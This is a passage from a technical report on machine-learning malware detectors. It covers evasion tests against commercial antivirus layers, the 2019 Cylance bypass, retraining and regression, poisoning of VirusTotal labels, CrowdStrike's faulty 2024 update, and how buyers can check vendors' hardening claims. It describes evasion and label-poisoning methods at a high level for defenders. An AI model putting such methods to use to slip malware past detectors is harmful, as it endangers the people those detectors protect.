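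In one test, 30 altered ransomware programs that the static scanners had missed were run on machines with the full products installed. Very few other tests of this kind have run the files. Two of the products blocked the ransomware. The third let all 30 programs run and encrypt the machine's files when it was offline, but detected all 30 when it had an internet connection.

The test used only thirty files and free versions of the products on Windows 7, but it is the best direct evidence that other layers of commercial products catch what their static scanners miss. The third product depended on its cloud layer, which stopped every file while the behavioural layer stopped none, so a customer without a connection had no effective protection against these files.

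Newer work suggests that leading products have become harder to fool with files made to evade public models. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) compared all the engines on VirusTotal with ten that an independent laboratory had recently rated as top products, and found that those ten resisted altered files better. None of the tools it tried could evade advanced classifiers within reasonable limits on time and file size. But the paper warns against treating VirusTotal results as results for the products, because the engines there may run with different settings, such as no cloud-based analysis.

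### Why the verdict does not identify the layer

These tests show whether a product flagged a file, but most don't show which part of the product made the decision. That makes both detections and misses easy to misread.

When an altered file gets through, the alteration may have lowered a model's score, changed a hash, broken a signature or caused the product's analysis to fail. Analysis failed for about half of the files that got past SLIFER. Product 3 in the VirusTotal test appears to have lost 41 points because of a broken match, so it would be a mistake to count that loss as evidence about any model's robustness. The alteration may also have stopped the file from working. In Yang and colleagues' check of 48 altered programs, about one in twelve no longer behaved as before.

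If a product still flags an altered file, its model could be robust, or a signature could equally have matched a part of the malware that the attack left alone. The tests used known malware, for which signatures are likely to exist. Song and colleagues chose files that more than 80% of VirusTotal's engines already flagged as malicious. The eleven products that AVHunter tested seemed to resist general-purpose attacks well, but detection collapsed when the researchers changed the right few bytes. Someone who had run only the general-purpose attacks might have attributed the resistance to the vendors' models when it came from signatures.

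Repeating a test adds another uncertainty. A product that flags an altered file a month later may have been trained on that file after the first test. Song and colleagues did not upload their altered files to VirusTotal because many vendors train on files uploaded there.

A tester can sometimes isolate a layer's effect by removing that layer, as Song and colleagues did when they disconnected the third product from the internet. Outside testers usually can't remove the signatures or the local model. The vendor can, but Kaspersky published no layer-by-layer results when it attacked its own network.

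### Three premises behind the claim about layers

The claim that vendors rely more on layered detection than on robust models depends on three premises: products are layered, the layers catch what the models miss, and vendors hold back robust models because the layers are enough. The evidence for these premises differs greatly.

Good evidence shows that these products use layered detection. Microsoft, Kaspersky, CrowdStrike and Bitdefender all describe several kinds of detector, and Ponte and colleagues found documentation of signature matching in Apple's built-in antivirus. Outside tests confirm that at least some of the layers work separately. A product that misses 30 ransomware programs offline and detects all of them online must have something on its servers that its local software lacks.

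Other layers catch some of the malware that the models miss, but how much depends on the attacker. SLIFER's other layers caught most of the files that had fooled its boosted trees, and two of the three products in the ransomware test blocked every file that had evaded their static scanners. In these tests, the attacker had targeted only one layer. When OBELISK's attackers also knew the signatures, the share of malware that the signatures stopped fell by two thirds, and the behavioural model made up for it only if it had been trained on the full dataset. AVHunter's results suggest that static layers do little to back each other up, since changing a few bytes usually defeated the whole static scan. This matches the earlier arithmetic about layers that miss the same files. Layers that use different evidence, such as behaviour or cloud data from other customers, have done better, but the evidence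 from commercial products is limited to one small test and the incidents that vendors have chosen to describe.

No published test has attacked the static, behavioural and cloud layers of a commercial product together. The second premise is therefore largely untested against attackers who prepare for several layers, though it has support against those who target only one.

The measurements don't show whether vendors hold back robust models because layered detection suffices, since none of them examined vendors' reasons. Song and colleagues offered three hypotheses for why professionally developed products could miss files after trivial changes. Simple features may give vendors a fast verdict with few false alarms. Vendors may concentrate on the malware that criminals use today, which seldom resembles the researchers' attacks. Or vendors may worry little about static evasion because they expect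 behavioural detection to catch the file when it runs. Only the third hypothesis, which Song and colleagues presented as a guess, attributes vendors' choices to layered detection.

Loss of accuracy explains the same facts at least as well. Adversarial training and monotonic constraints usually lowered detection of ordinary malware or caused more false alarms, which a vendor would have reason to avoid even if it had no other layers. Kaspersky comes closest to the premise when it points to the other layers behind its static model. But its researchers also found no defence for that model that worked well, which is a simpler reason for not shipping one.

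Google, Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft have each deployed a hardened model. Microsoft made its monotonic models one of Defender's layers, and it could accept their lower detection rate because Defender also had more accurate models to compensate.

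## Repairing and retraining a detector after it has been evaded

CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product from the BlackBerry subsidiary Cylance, relied much more than Defender on one neural network. When researchers published a way to evade that network in July 2019, Cylance had to repair it within days. Its notices show what a vendor can change that quickly.

### The Cylance bypass of July 2019

Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian company Skylight Cyber published their findings on 18 July without warning Cylance first. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the analysis, the bypass and the write-up took them about a week. They wanted a product that relied almost purely on AI, and Cylance's was easy to obtain.

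The network strongly favoured files containing text typical of one popular video game. SC Media traced this bias to Cylance's programmers, who had allowlisted some of the game's files. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes a separate mechanism that could override the network's score for certain families of programs. The researchers suspected that Cylance had added it in a hurry to correct the network's mistakes, which would mean that the weakness came from an earlier repair.

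Skylight Cyber added the text to 384 malicious files. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* puts the success rate at over 83%, while Skylight Cyber's own post says close to 90%. Cylance reported 50% in its internal tests, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US organisation that publishes notices of software flaws. CERT/CC considered the attacker's effort low at either rate, and even at 50% an attacker would need only two attempts on average.

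Cylance disputed that the bypass was "universal", saying that it defeated one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. A method that fails on half of all files isn't universal, but a failure of the main component matters more in a product with few other defenses.

The repair had three parts:

1. Cylance added tamper checks to the parser, the software that reads a file and extracts its features. The checks look for manipulated features and stop them from affecting the score.
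2. It changed the model to detect when certain features carry too much weight.
3. It removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

Incer and colleagues also removed manipulable features when preparing their monotonic detector, but Cylance did not say that its repaired model was monotonic or whether it had retrained the network. Ashkenazy had told SearchSecurity that Cylance could quickly produce a hotfix to block the known trick, but that attackers would easily defeat the hotfix. He thought a lasting repair required choosing new features, depending far less on text, retraining the model and validating it thoroughly.

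CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the published bypass and make similar ones harder to find, but judged that attackers could "almost certainly" still manipulate the remaining features enough. It based this on evidence from neural networks in other fields, such as facial recognition, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files made them harder to manipulate. Kaspersky later provided some evidence in its 2021 experiment, in which an attack that left the text features unchanged still removed most of the detections made by Kaspersky's network.

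CERT/CC therefore advised developers to keep signatures, rules and other traditional methods alongside machine learning, and to test their models with public attack toolkits. CERT/CC and Cylance both told customers to use layers of protection that did not depend on the repaired model. CERT/CC advised adding detection elsewhere, for example on email servers. Cylance's notice to its resellers, reproduced in Integrity360's *BlackBerry Cylance Resolution on Bypass Disclosure*, recommended switching on the product's memory protection and script control in blocking mode.

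The repair reached customers unevenly. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) announced on 21 July, three days after the disclosure, that it had fixed its cloud-based scoring and would update the software on customers' machines over the next few days. By the end of July it had told CERT/CC that the problem was "fully remediated". On 7 September, 51 days after the disclosure, Skylight Cyber wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told Skylight that the business edition was fixed, but Skylight could not check this. Cylance's notices give no detection rate for the repaired model, so the repair belongs in the second grade of evidence, which covers defenses reported as deployed but without results.

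### From blocking one file to replacing the model

Vendors can respond to a bypass in several ways, and the fastest ones stop the fewest files. Blocking a file's hash stops only that file. A rule stops any file that matches its pattern, and a similarity-hash record of the kind Kaspersky uses stops a group of near-identical files. Changing the model's features can stop a whole method of evasion, but it affects every file's score, so it needs much more testing.

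According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sends behavioural rules, which it calls Rapid Response Content, directly from its servers, but updates the AI models on customers' machines only when it releases a new version of the sensor. Each version goes first to CrowdStrike's own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers may stay one or two versions behind, so a repaired model can be finished long before every customer has it.

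| Repair | Published time | What the time refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Block the file | 14 minutes | From the first download of Bad Rabbit to Defender's first block, 2017 |
| Add a rule | Same day | CrowdStrike's final stress test and first release of a new kind of rule, March 2024 |
| Change the parser and features on the servers | 3 days | From the Cylance disclosure to the cloud fix, 2019 |
| Change them on customers' machines | "Next few days" | Cylance's forecast for its main product |
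| Retrain and ship the model | Weeks to months | Customers' usual wait for a model that corrects a false alarm, 2020 |

These times come from different companies and measure different things, so they give only a rough idea of scale. CrowdStrike's rule, for example, needed a sensor feature the company had released a week earlier.

Vendors seldom publish how often they retrain. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives*, which had a co-author at Elastic, states that most corporate antivirus providers collect reports of false alarms and ship a new model once a quarter. This is the clearest figure available, but it is six years old and covers false alarms, not evasion, so it is weak evidence for how long a vendor takes to retrain after a bypass today. Cylance said in 2019 that its models needed "periodic retraining" and that it was on its sixth generation, and CrowdStrike says it keeps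 its models up to date with what its sensors and analysts find, but neither gives an interval. Vendors can update models on their own servers more often because customers don't have to install anything.

Vendors have to retrain even when nobody has found a bypass, because malware changes. Elastic's *Beware Steep Decline* describes the resulting loss of detection as a particular problem in security, and Harang's *Measuring the Speed of the Red Queen's Race* (2018) illustrates it with a simplified model that went wrong after six weeks. *Trident* (2026) describes the usual remedy, active learning. Experts label selected new files, often those least like the training data, and the developer adds them to the training set and retrains.

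A retrained model can detect less malware than a fixed one in some months. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compared a fixed model with one retrained every month on a dated collection of Windows programs. In September 2020 the retrained model detected 99.5% of malware and the fixed one 96.2%, but in February 2020 the retrained model detected 95.9% and the fixed one 98.6%. The fixed model also flagged 0.62% of harmless files that February, six times its target, while the retrained one flagged 0.03%. Much of the retrained model's apparent loss may therefore come from the threshold, which a vendor has to check every time it retrains.

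Retraining only when the data change noticeably uses fewer resources than retraining at regular intervals. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) found across 400 experiments that it was only slightly less accurate. But it suits gradual change better than a bypass, because an attacker who alters a few dozen files may cause serious harm without shifting the overall data enough to trigger retraining.

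### Files that the old model classified correctly

A new model can be more accurate overall and still make mistakes that the old one did not. Krisiloff (2019), in *Churning Out Machine Learning Models*, measured this for the security company FireEye. He called it "bad churn" and defined it as

bad churn = (test files that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all test files).

Krisiloff trained a model of 1,000 decision trees on Windows programs from January to August 2017, then ran it on files from September and October to simulate customer use. He added the files it misclassified in those two months to the training data, retrained it, and tested both versions on files from November and December. The retrained model corrected roughly 700 of the original's errors and introduced 246 new ones.

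| Model | Accuracy | Bad churn |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.10% | – |
| Retrained from scratch | 99.33% | 0.12% (246 files) |
| Original with 100 trees added | 99.34% | 0.05% (113 files) |
| Retrained with less weight on files the original got wrong | 99.38% | 0.09% |

Adding trees to the existing model more than halved the new mistakes because most of the old model stayed in place. It also corrected 84% of the errors that Krisiloff had added to the training data. But this method works only if the features stay the same, and Cylance's repair removed some. A vendor that removes features could still retrain with adjusted weights on the training files. Krisiloff had not expected either method to be more accurate than ordinary retraining. He suggested that some files the original model seemed to misclassify were in fact mislabeled, so giving them less weight reduced the harm from those labels.

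He does not say how many of the 246 were false alarms. A vendor that aims for one false alarm in 100,000 harmless files could tolerate only one or two in a test of about 200,000 files. FireEye said that its data scientists used these techniques in their work for customers, but it published no figures from its products.

A retrained model's new mistakes can also make the other detection layers less accurate. Krisiloff gives the example of a system that raises an alert if a model scores a web address above 0.9, or above 0.5 when the address is also on an unreliable blocklist. If a retrained model gives every .com address a higher score, the vendor may have to adjust those rules to keep the system as accurate as before. Microsoft's stacked ensemble similarly depends on its base models' old scores, because it used them to learn how much weight to give each model.

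The problem gets worse when a vendor saves time by training mainly on new files. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) calls it a "security regression" when a detector misses malware after an update that it caught before. Across three collections of Android apps, updates made detectors miss up to 3% to 6% of the malware they had previously caught. Signatures still recognise exact copies of that malware, but fail on slightly modified ones. *MADAR* (2025) describes how an attacker could exploit this by reintroducing old malware that the model no longer detects. Vendors can remedy this by keeping old files in the training set, but each round of training then takes longer.

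Hardening can cause regression too. *Updating Windows Malware Detectors* (2024) found that models retrained to resist altered programs misclassified files that their predecessors had handled correctly. The paper proposes leaving the existing detector unchanged and adding a separate model to look for altered files. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), strong adversarial training of a detector already adapted to newer malware reduced its detection of unaltered malware by 32% to 44%. A vendor that responded to a bypass this way would miss far more ordinary malware than the bypass was likely to let through. Monotonic models at least keep their resistance to added content through every update, because the constraint is part of their design. Herzog and colleagues found that this resistance lasted through 30 months of retraining.

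*Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* takes the idea of a small change furthest. It corrects one false alarm directly on the customer's machine, without a new model from the vendor. Suppose that the last layer of a network multiplies a file's features x by weights w and flags the file if the total, w · x, is positive. For a harmless file that the model has flagged, the correction is

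w′ = w − τx, where τ = (1 + w · x) / ‖x‖².

‖x‖² is the sum of the squared feature values. If the file's total is 0.5 and ‖x‖² is 5, then τ is 0.3 and the new total is 0.5 − 0.3 × 5 = −1, so the model now allows the file. No smaller change to the weights would bring the total down to −1. In tests on macros, the method cut false alarms by a factor of 23 on average, and customers did not have to send confidential documents to the vendor.

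Someone could mark malware as harmless. To guard against this, the product would compare the old and new weights on summaries of the training data and warn the user if overall accuracy fell too far. That could catch a correction that damages the whole model, but it might miss one that lets through only one malware family. Cylance's override seems to have had a similar purpose, and attackers can always try to make malware resemble the harmless files that an exception covers. The method was a research proposal, and the paper does not say that Elastic deployed it.

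### Poisoned labels

Retraining after a bypass also depends on correct labels for new files arriving quickly, and attackers can interfere with those labels. Many developers take these labels from antivirus verdicts, often through VirusTotal. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, tested what happens when someone submits files altered so that antivirus engines give the wrong verdict. An altered file still looks almost the same as the original to a machine-learning model, so a model trained on the wrong label learns to misjudge the original too.

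In one study, researchers trained eight detectors on labels from 13 antivirus engines and chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets. When planted files made up just 0.06% of the training data for each target, the detectors misclassified an average of 92.08% of the targets. Their F1 score on other files fell by at most 0.15 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The attack still worked on 82.14% of targets against the best of the six poisoning defences the researchers tried.

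The attack would be harder against a large vendor. If it needs the same 0.06% of the training set at any scale, which Yang and colleagues did not test, an attacker would need 600 files for each target in a set of one million, but about 180,000 in the collection of about 300 million that Kaspersky used in its 2021 experiment. Someone would probably notice that many. Vendors with their own analysts and sandboxes also depend less on other companies' verdicts. But a team rushing to fix a bypass may be tempted to accept outside labels for files that its own experts have not yet examined.

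In tests on VirusTotal itself, altered harmless programs drew enough detections to be labelled malicious under the thresholds researchers commonly use. Altered malware drew far fewer detections, but Yang and colleagues describe this only as a potential risk. On this evidence, planting false alarms is easier than getting malware labelled harmless.

### Repeated attacks and the time between repairs

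Attackers can keep using a bypass while the vendor collects files, labels them and retrains. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) describes these delays as exploitable windows. The paper tests whether one round of retraining closes them, but does not measure how long they last.

In one experiment, researchers trained a detector for each of three malware families, attacked each one with an automatic tool, retrained it on the files that evaded detection, and attacked it again. In a longer version, they repeated the cycle for three to five rounds and kept all the earlier altered files in the training data.

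| Malware family | Evasion before retraining | After one round | After repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

One round of retraining nearly solved the problem for Mokes but barely helped with DCRat, where the attacker found other changes that worked. For Strab, the average number of attempts per successful evasion rose from 31 to 80 after one round and to 3,118 after all five. A vendor that waited for real attackers to supply the evasive samples for each round, and shipped a new model once a quarter, would need 15 months for five rounds. It can avoid most of that wait by attacking its own model before release, as Kaspersky and CrowdStrike say they do.

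The experiment used only 500 files per detector, half of them malicious, and the 1.89% for Strab is one file in 53. The researchers used the same attack tool for training and for the final test, so the near-zero rates show resistance only to that tool. They also had too few harmless files to measure how the repeated rounds would affect false alarms at a vendor's threshold.

A mathematical model makes the role of delay clearer. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, studied testing and repair for AI systems in general. Suppose that N attacks exist, that each round of testing finds any unrepaired attack with a probability of at least ε, and that the defender repairs everything it finds before the next round. If no repair is ever undone, the chance that some attack remains after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ. It follows that

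t ≥ ln(N/δ) / ε

rounds are enough to repair every attack with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

With 1,000 possible attacks, a 10% chance of finding each one per round and a target probability of 95%, this gives ln(20,000)/0.1, or about 100 rounds. That takes a little over three months at one round a day, or 25 years at one round a quarter. The real gap is smaller, because a quarter's testing should find more than a day's, but the comparison shows why vendors keep a fast channel for rules and records alongside their slow one for models.

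The result requires that no repair is ever undone, so it no longer holds under security regression, when each new model forgets some of what the last one learned. It also doesn't hold if the attacker has unlimited options. Majumdar and Chavan show that when the number of possible attacks keeps growing, a defender can eventually repair every particular attack and still have some attack open at every moment. Malware detectors are closer to this case because the Windows file format leaves so much room for added content. In Majumdar and Chavan's numerical experiments, spending on faster repair shortens a compromise without making it less likely, while spending on testing in advance can prevent it.

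### CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024

Fast repairs carry their own risk. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out new behavioural rules through its fast channel, and Windows computers that received them began to crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, but by then it had disabled millions of devices, according to The Hacker News (2024). Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had already crashed. CrowdStrike reported on 29 July that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online.

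The fault did not involve an AI model. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the rules as separate from the sensor's AI detection. The fault began in February 2024, when a new sensor version added a type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse communication between programs. The rule type's definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

This did no harm for almost five months, because every rule of that kind accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to read it. One of the rules released on 19 July required a specific value. To check it, the sensor tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20 and accessed memory outside the list. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed Windows.

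Several checks had missed the mismatch. The automated tests for the new kind of rule used 12 cases, all of which accepted any value in the 21st field. The program that checks rules before release was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 inputs. CrowdStrike had tested the new kind of rule thoroughly in March, and the four rules it then released worked without trouble. Relying on those results, it released the July rules without first running them on a sensor or starting with a small group of customers.

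CrowdStrike then changed both the software and the way it releases rules:

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| Nothing compared the number of inputs when CrowdStrike built the sensor | An automatic check, in use from 27 July 2024 |
| The sensor could read past the end of its list | A check while the sensor runs, added on 25 July, with a hotfix for existing versions due by 9 August |
| The rule checker assumed 21 inputs | New checks, due by 19 August |
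| Tests accepted any value in the 21st field | Tests with a specific value in every field |
| CrowdStrike tested each kind of rule but not each rule | A test of every new rule before release |
| Rules went to all customers at once | Release in stages, with a pause after each and a way to withdraw the rule |
| Customers could not delay rules | A choice of when and where to install them |

It also hired two outside companies to review the sensor's code. The published report contains no figures on how the new process has performed since.

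Releasing an update in stages delays protection, most of all for customers in the last group. The delay would have been worthwhile in July 2024. Releasing to a small group first would have revealed the crashes within minutes, because the sensor failed at the next relevant event after it loaded the rules. CrowdStrike also expects staged releases to catch sudden rises in false alarms, like those that led Defender to remove genuine DigiCert certificates in 2026.

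Gradual release is much less useful for catching security regressions. Customers notice a crash or a wave of false alarms, but they get no alert when a new model stops recognising an old malware family. The vendor has to check for that loss before release by running the new model on stored malware that the old one caught, including altered copies from earlier bypasses.

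## Checking a vendor's claim that its detector is hardened

Customers cannot see whether a vendor tested a new model on stored malware before releasing it. They mostly see scores and awards from testing laboratories, which vendors quote in their marketing. These scores measure how well a product stops malware already in circulation, so a buyer who wants to know how well it resists evasion has to ask for other evidence.

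### What the public tests measure

AV-TEST, a laboratory in Magdeburg, awards up to six points each for protection, speed and avoiding false alarms. *16 security solutions for Windows 11 clients in companies* (Selinger, 2026) describes its March and April 2026 round, which tested 16 business products against nearly 25,000 malicious files. Some files were brand new, and others had circulated for days, so vendors should have known them. Every product scored 17.5 or 18 out of 18, so the scores give a buyer little basis for choosing among them. The July and August round covered 30 home and business products (Mittelstand Cafe, *Virenschutz unter Windows 11 für Privatanwender&Unternehmen (Juli/August 2026)*, 2026).

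The false-alarm test is more useful. The testers copied nearly 1.5 million harmless files to each machine, and no product flagged more than one. With 95% confidence, one false alarm in that many files puts the true rate below about 3 in a million for files of that kind. Other kinds of harmless files can trigger more false alarms. Trellix earned full marks here, but in the same spring it raised between 31 and 65 false alarms on uncommon and non-business software in AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026).

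That test also covered 16 products and used 1,000 recent malicious files. Each product scanned the files as they arrived. The testers then ran whatever the scan had missed, with an internet connection, and counted a failure only if the product neither prevented nor reversed the malware's changes. Scores ranged from 96.0% to 100%. The score covers the whole product, so a file the static model missed counts as a success if the behaviour monitor stopped it.

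Vendors choose the settings for this test. Elastic set its malware threshold to "aggressive" and stopped all 1,000 files, but it raised between 31 and 65 false alarms on the uncommon software. Kaspersky stopped 99.6% and raised at most five. Bitdefender switched off HyperDetect, its adjustable machine-learning layer, so its 99.5% score doesn't show how well HyperDetect works. Buyers who rely on a published score should check whether they would run the product with the same settings.

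Cisco, G Data, SenseOn and VIPRE all use Bitdefender's engine alongside their own protection. A company that installs one of these products on its computers and another on its email servers may get two layers that miss the same files.

The AV-Comparatives test that comes closest to testing evasion is optional. For *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025* (2025), the testers built 15 attacks by hand, many of them disguised, and tried them on six vendors' products. Bitdefender, CrowdStrike and ESET stopped all 15, Avast and Kaspersky each stopped 13, and NetSecurity stopped nine. The report also gives the stage at which each product acted. Bitdefender stopped 13 attacks before they ran, while CrowdStrike stopped seven before they ran and eight as they started.

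This is the closest thing to a public breakdown by layer, but it has gaps. Only vendors confident of doing well are likely to enter. Most entrants left out or disabled their EDR components, and AV-Comparatives thinks this may be because some EDR functions slow computers down or raise false alarms. The testers also used the same 15 attacks on every product, whereas a determined attacker would keep adjusting one attack until a particular product missed it. In 2026, 11 of 14 products passed a longer AV-Comparatives test that follows attacks through several stages, according to *Toughest Test Yet* (2026).

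MITRE's evaluations imitate the known methods of real hacking groups and record what each product detects and blocks. The 2025 round imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored one. MITRE (2025) does not rank the vendors, and some make their own claims of 100%. A Forrester analyst quoted by SecurityWeek warned that a vendor claiming this is probably showing selected results, using unrealistic settings or treating the exercise as a competition.

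Fewer vendors are also taking part in MITRE's evaluations. Poireault (2026) counts 30 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all withdrew from the 2025 round, so buyers can't use MITRE's latest published results to compare them with CrowdStrike or Sophos. Palo Alto Networks (2025) said it was redirecting its engineering and testing resources, and SentinelOne (2025) also cited its product priorities. MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, said the 2025 test may have been too hard.

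A new test called PIVOT may restore part of the comparison. SE Labs, a London laboratory, has been running it since July 2026 by imitating known attack groups. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos, Fortinet and Broadcom have joined, and SE Labs expects to publish results in January 2027. It says the results will separate products that interrupted an attack early from those that raised an alert but let the attacker continue.

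### Why a high score says little about altered files

AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026) cautions that a score of 100% means only that the product blocked the widespread malware in the test. The SE Labs tests for the second quarter of 2026 used live public threats and targeted attacks with well-established techniques, according to AMTSO's *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026). (AMTSO is the industry's testing-standards body.)

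Tests on known threats do not measure resistance to evasion. If a product stops 99.7% of collected malware, a customer who encounters a random file from that collection has a 0.3% chance of infection. An attacker who targets the product sends only a version that it misses, so the 99.7% detection rate offers little protection. In the AVHunter experiments, alterations aimed at each scanner's weak points worked far more often than general-purpose ones.

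OBELISK, by Ponte and colleagues, criticizes public benchmarks for counting detections and false alarms on fixed sets of files without measuring robustness. Outsiders therefore don't know how easily attackers can evade the top-scoring products.

### EXE-Bench

Some of the same researchers have built a benchmark that includes resistance, though for research models and not for products. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, trained 30 static detectors on the same Windows programs, all from 2017 or earlier. Each detector gets four marks between 0 and 1:

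- *Accuracy* is the F1 score on new files from the same period. Where the model allows it, the threshold gives a 1% false-positive rate.
- *Ageing* is the average F1 score on programs dated 2019 to 2022, with more weight on periods that have more files.
- *Resistance* is roughly the share of altered malware that the model still detects, averaged over attacks that change anything from a few bytes to several megabytes.
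- *Speed* is e⁻ᵗ, where t is the average time in seconds to judge a file on an ordinary processor.

The overall score is the average of the four. These are the top four models and a few instructive ones from lower down:

| Model | Overall | Accuracy | Ageing | Resistance | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on EMBER features | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| BBDnn, a network that reads about 100 kilobytes of a file | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
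| BBDnn, voting over fixed-size pieces of the file | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| BBDnn, voting over a fixed number of pieces | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| MalConv | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| ResNet18, which treats the file as a picture | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| BBDnn, voting over copies with random bytes deleted | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| NGramConv, voting over copies with random bytes masked (last place) | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

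MalConv ties for the highest accuracy, 0.99, but detects less than a fifth of the altered malware. A vendor could truthfully advertise that accuracy, but a buyer could not learn from it how well the detector resists evasion.

The researchers conclude that hand-designed features still beat learning from raw bytes, but they tested only one feature-based model, so their evidence supports this only for EMBER with boosted trees. Their explanation is still plausible. The bytes of code and data change a lot from year to year, while the information in a program's header, including the functions it imports, changes less. EMBER summarises that header information directly, whereas a neural network has to learn it from the bytes, and about 600,000 training files may be too few for that.

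BBDnn nearly tied because much of the content that the attacks injected fell outside the 100 kilobytes it reads, so enlarging the attack made little difference. The researchers acknowledge this advantage, which other kinds of attack might remove.

Of the 30 models, 24 use smoothing, in which the detector judges many pieces or randomly altered copies of a file and takes a majority vote. This can guarantee that small changes to the file won't change the verdict. The guarantee no longer holds when an attacker injects large amounts of harmless content, because many of the pieces then look harmless and can outvote the rest. Attacking the smoothed models directly would have taken too much computation, so the researchers reused files made to fool the other models. The smoothed models' true resistance is therefore probably lower than their scores.

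The ranking depends on what a vendor needs. The BBDnn version that votes over copies with deleted bytes takes about three seconds per file and ranks 22nd. It ranks fourth if speed is ignored, so a vendor might reasonably run it on its own servers. The boosted trees take about 0.14 seconds per file, including feature extraction, which is far more than the few milliseconds Microsoft allows its local models. Once the features exist, the trees can be retrained in four minutes, which helps when a vendor needs to repair them.

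For a buyer, the main limits of EXE-Bench are that it covers only static models, attacks only unpacked programs and uses a threshold far looser than a commercial one. It also omits adversarial training because of the computing time, although vendors claim to use that method more often than any other.

### How prepared organisations say they are

Buyers may also come across a 2020 Microsoft post in which 25 of 28 businesses indicated that they "don't have the right tools in place" to secure their machine-learning systems. The finding may be reported more broadly, as 25 of 28 organisations being unprepared to secure their machine learning. Microsoft spoke to Fortune 500 companies, governments, non-profits and smaller organisations, and does not say whether any of them sold security products, so the finding is not evidence about antivirus vendors. Microsoft had been running monotonic models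 in Defender for about two years by then.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), which includes interviews with industry professionals, summarises an earlier study of 72 participants. That study concluded that machine-learning practitioners had little awareness of security and privacy threats because they put functionality first.

These surveys probably describe companies that buy detectors better than the vendors that sell them. A company whose staff have never tested a model against altered files will struggle to judge a vendor's test, and may do better to hire a laboratory.

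### A procedure for checking the claim

1. Ask which of the four grades of evidence the claim belongs to, from deployed with published results down to inferred by outsiders, and ask for the document that supports it.
2. Ask for the detection rate on the same malware before and after alteration, at one stated false-positive rate. Ask also who altered the files, whether they aimed the changes at this detector and whether the altered files still ran.
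3. Test each layer alone, and then the whole product.
4. Test without an internet connection, and then with one.
5. Repeat the test after an update.

A buyer can do most of this with a trial licence and files from a laboratory. Testing each layer alone usually requires the vendor's help, because customers can turn off some layers in the settings but rarely the signatures or the local model. Product teams can remove any layer, and should rerun the attack each time they do.

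### A gain that comes from the threshold

Suppose a vendor announces that its hardened model detects 720 of 1,000 altered malicious files, up from 600. The figures here are invented, and the last column uses the 990,000 harmless files a day from earlier examples:

| Model and threshold | Altered malware detected | False-positive rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, as shipped | 600 | 0.01% | 99 |
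| New model, as announced | 720 | 0.1% | 990 |
| Old model with a looser threshold | 720 | 0.1% | 990 |
| New model with a stricter threshold | 600 | 0.01% | 99 |

At the same false-positive rate, the two models perform equally well, so the vendor has gained nothing from hardening. The hardened model's 120 detections come with ten times as many false alarms, and the vendor could have had the same detections by loosening the old model's threshold.

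A vendor can mislead buyers unintentionally if it keeps the old threshold after retraining and forgets to measure the false-positive rate again. Buyers can ask how many harmless files the vendor used to set each threshold, and whether those files included packed and uncommon software.

The detection rate on unaltered malware belongs in the same answer, since adversarial training can lower it.

### How many files are enough

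A test with no evasions does not prove that evasion is impossible. If each altered file has a probability p of getting through, the chance that none of n independent files does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no evasions is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large.

| Trials | Result | True rate could still be, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | No evasions (a perfect score in the Advanced Threat Protection Test) | up to 18% |
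| 300 | No evasions | up to 1% |
| 300 | One evasion | up to 1.6% |
| 3,000 | No evasions | up to 0.1% |
| 300,000 | No false alarms on harmless files | up to 1 in 100,000 |

Buyers can rarely check a vendor's false-positive rate by themselves. As the last row shows, supporting a claim of 1 in 100,000 takes a test of 300,000 varied harmless files with no false alarms.

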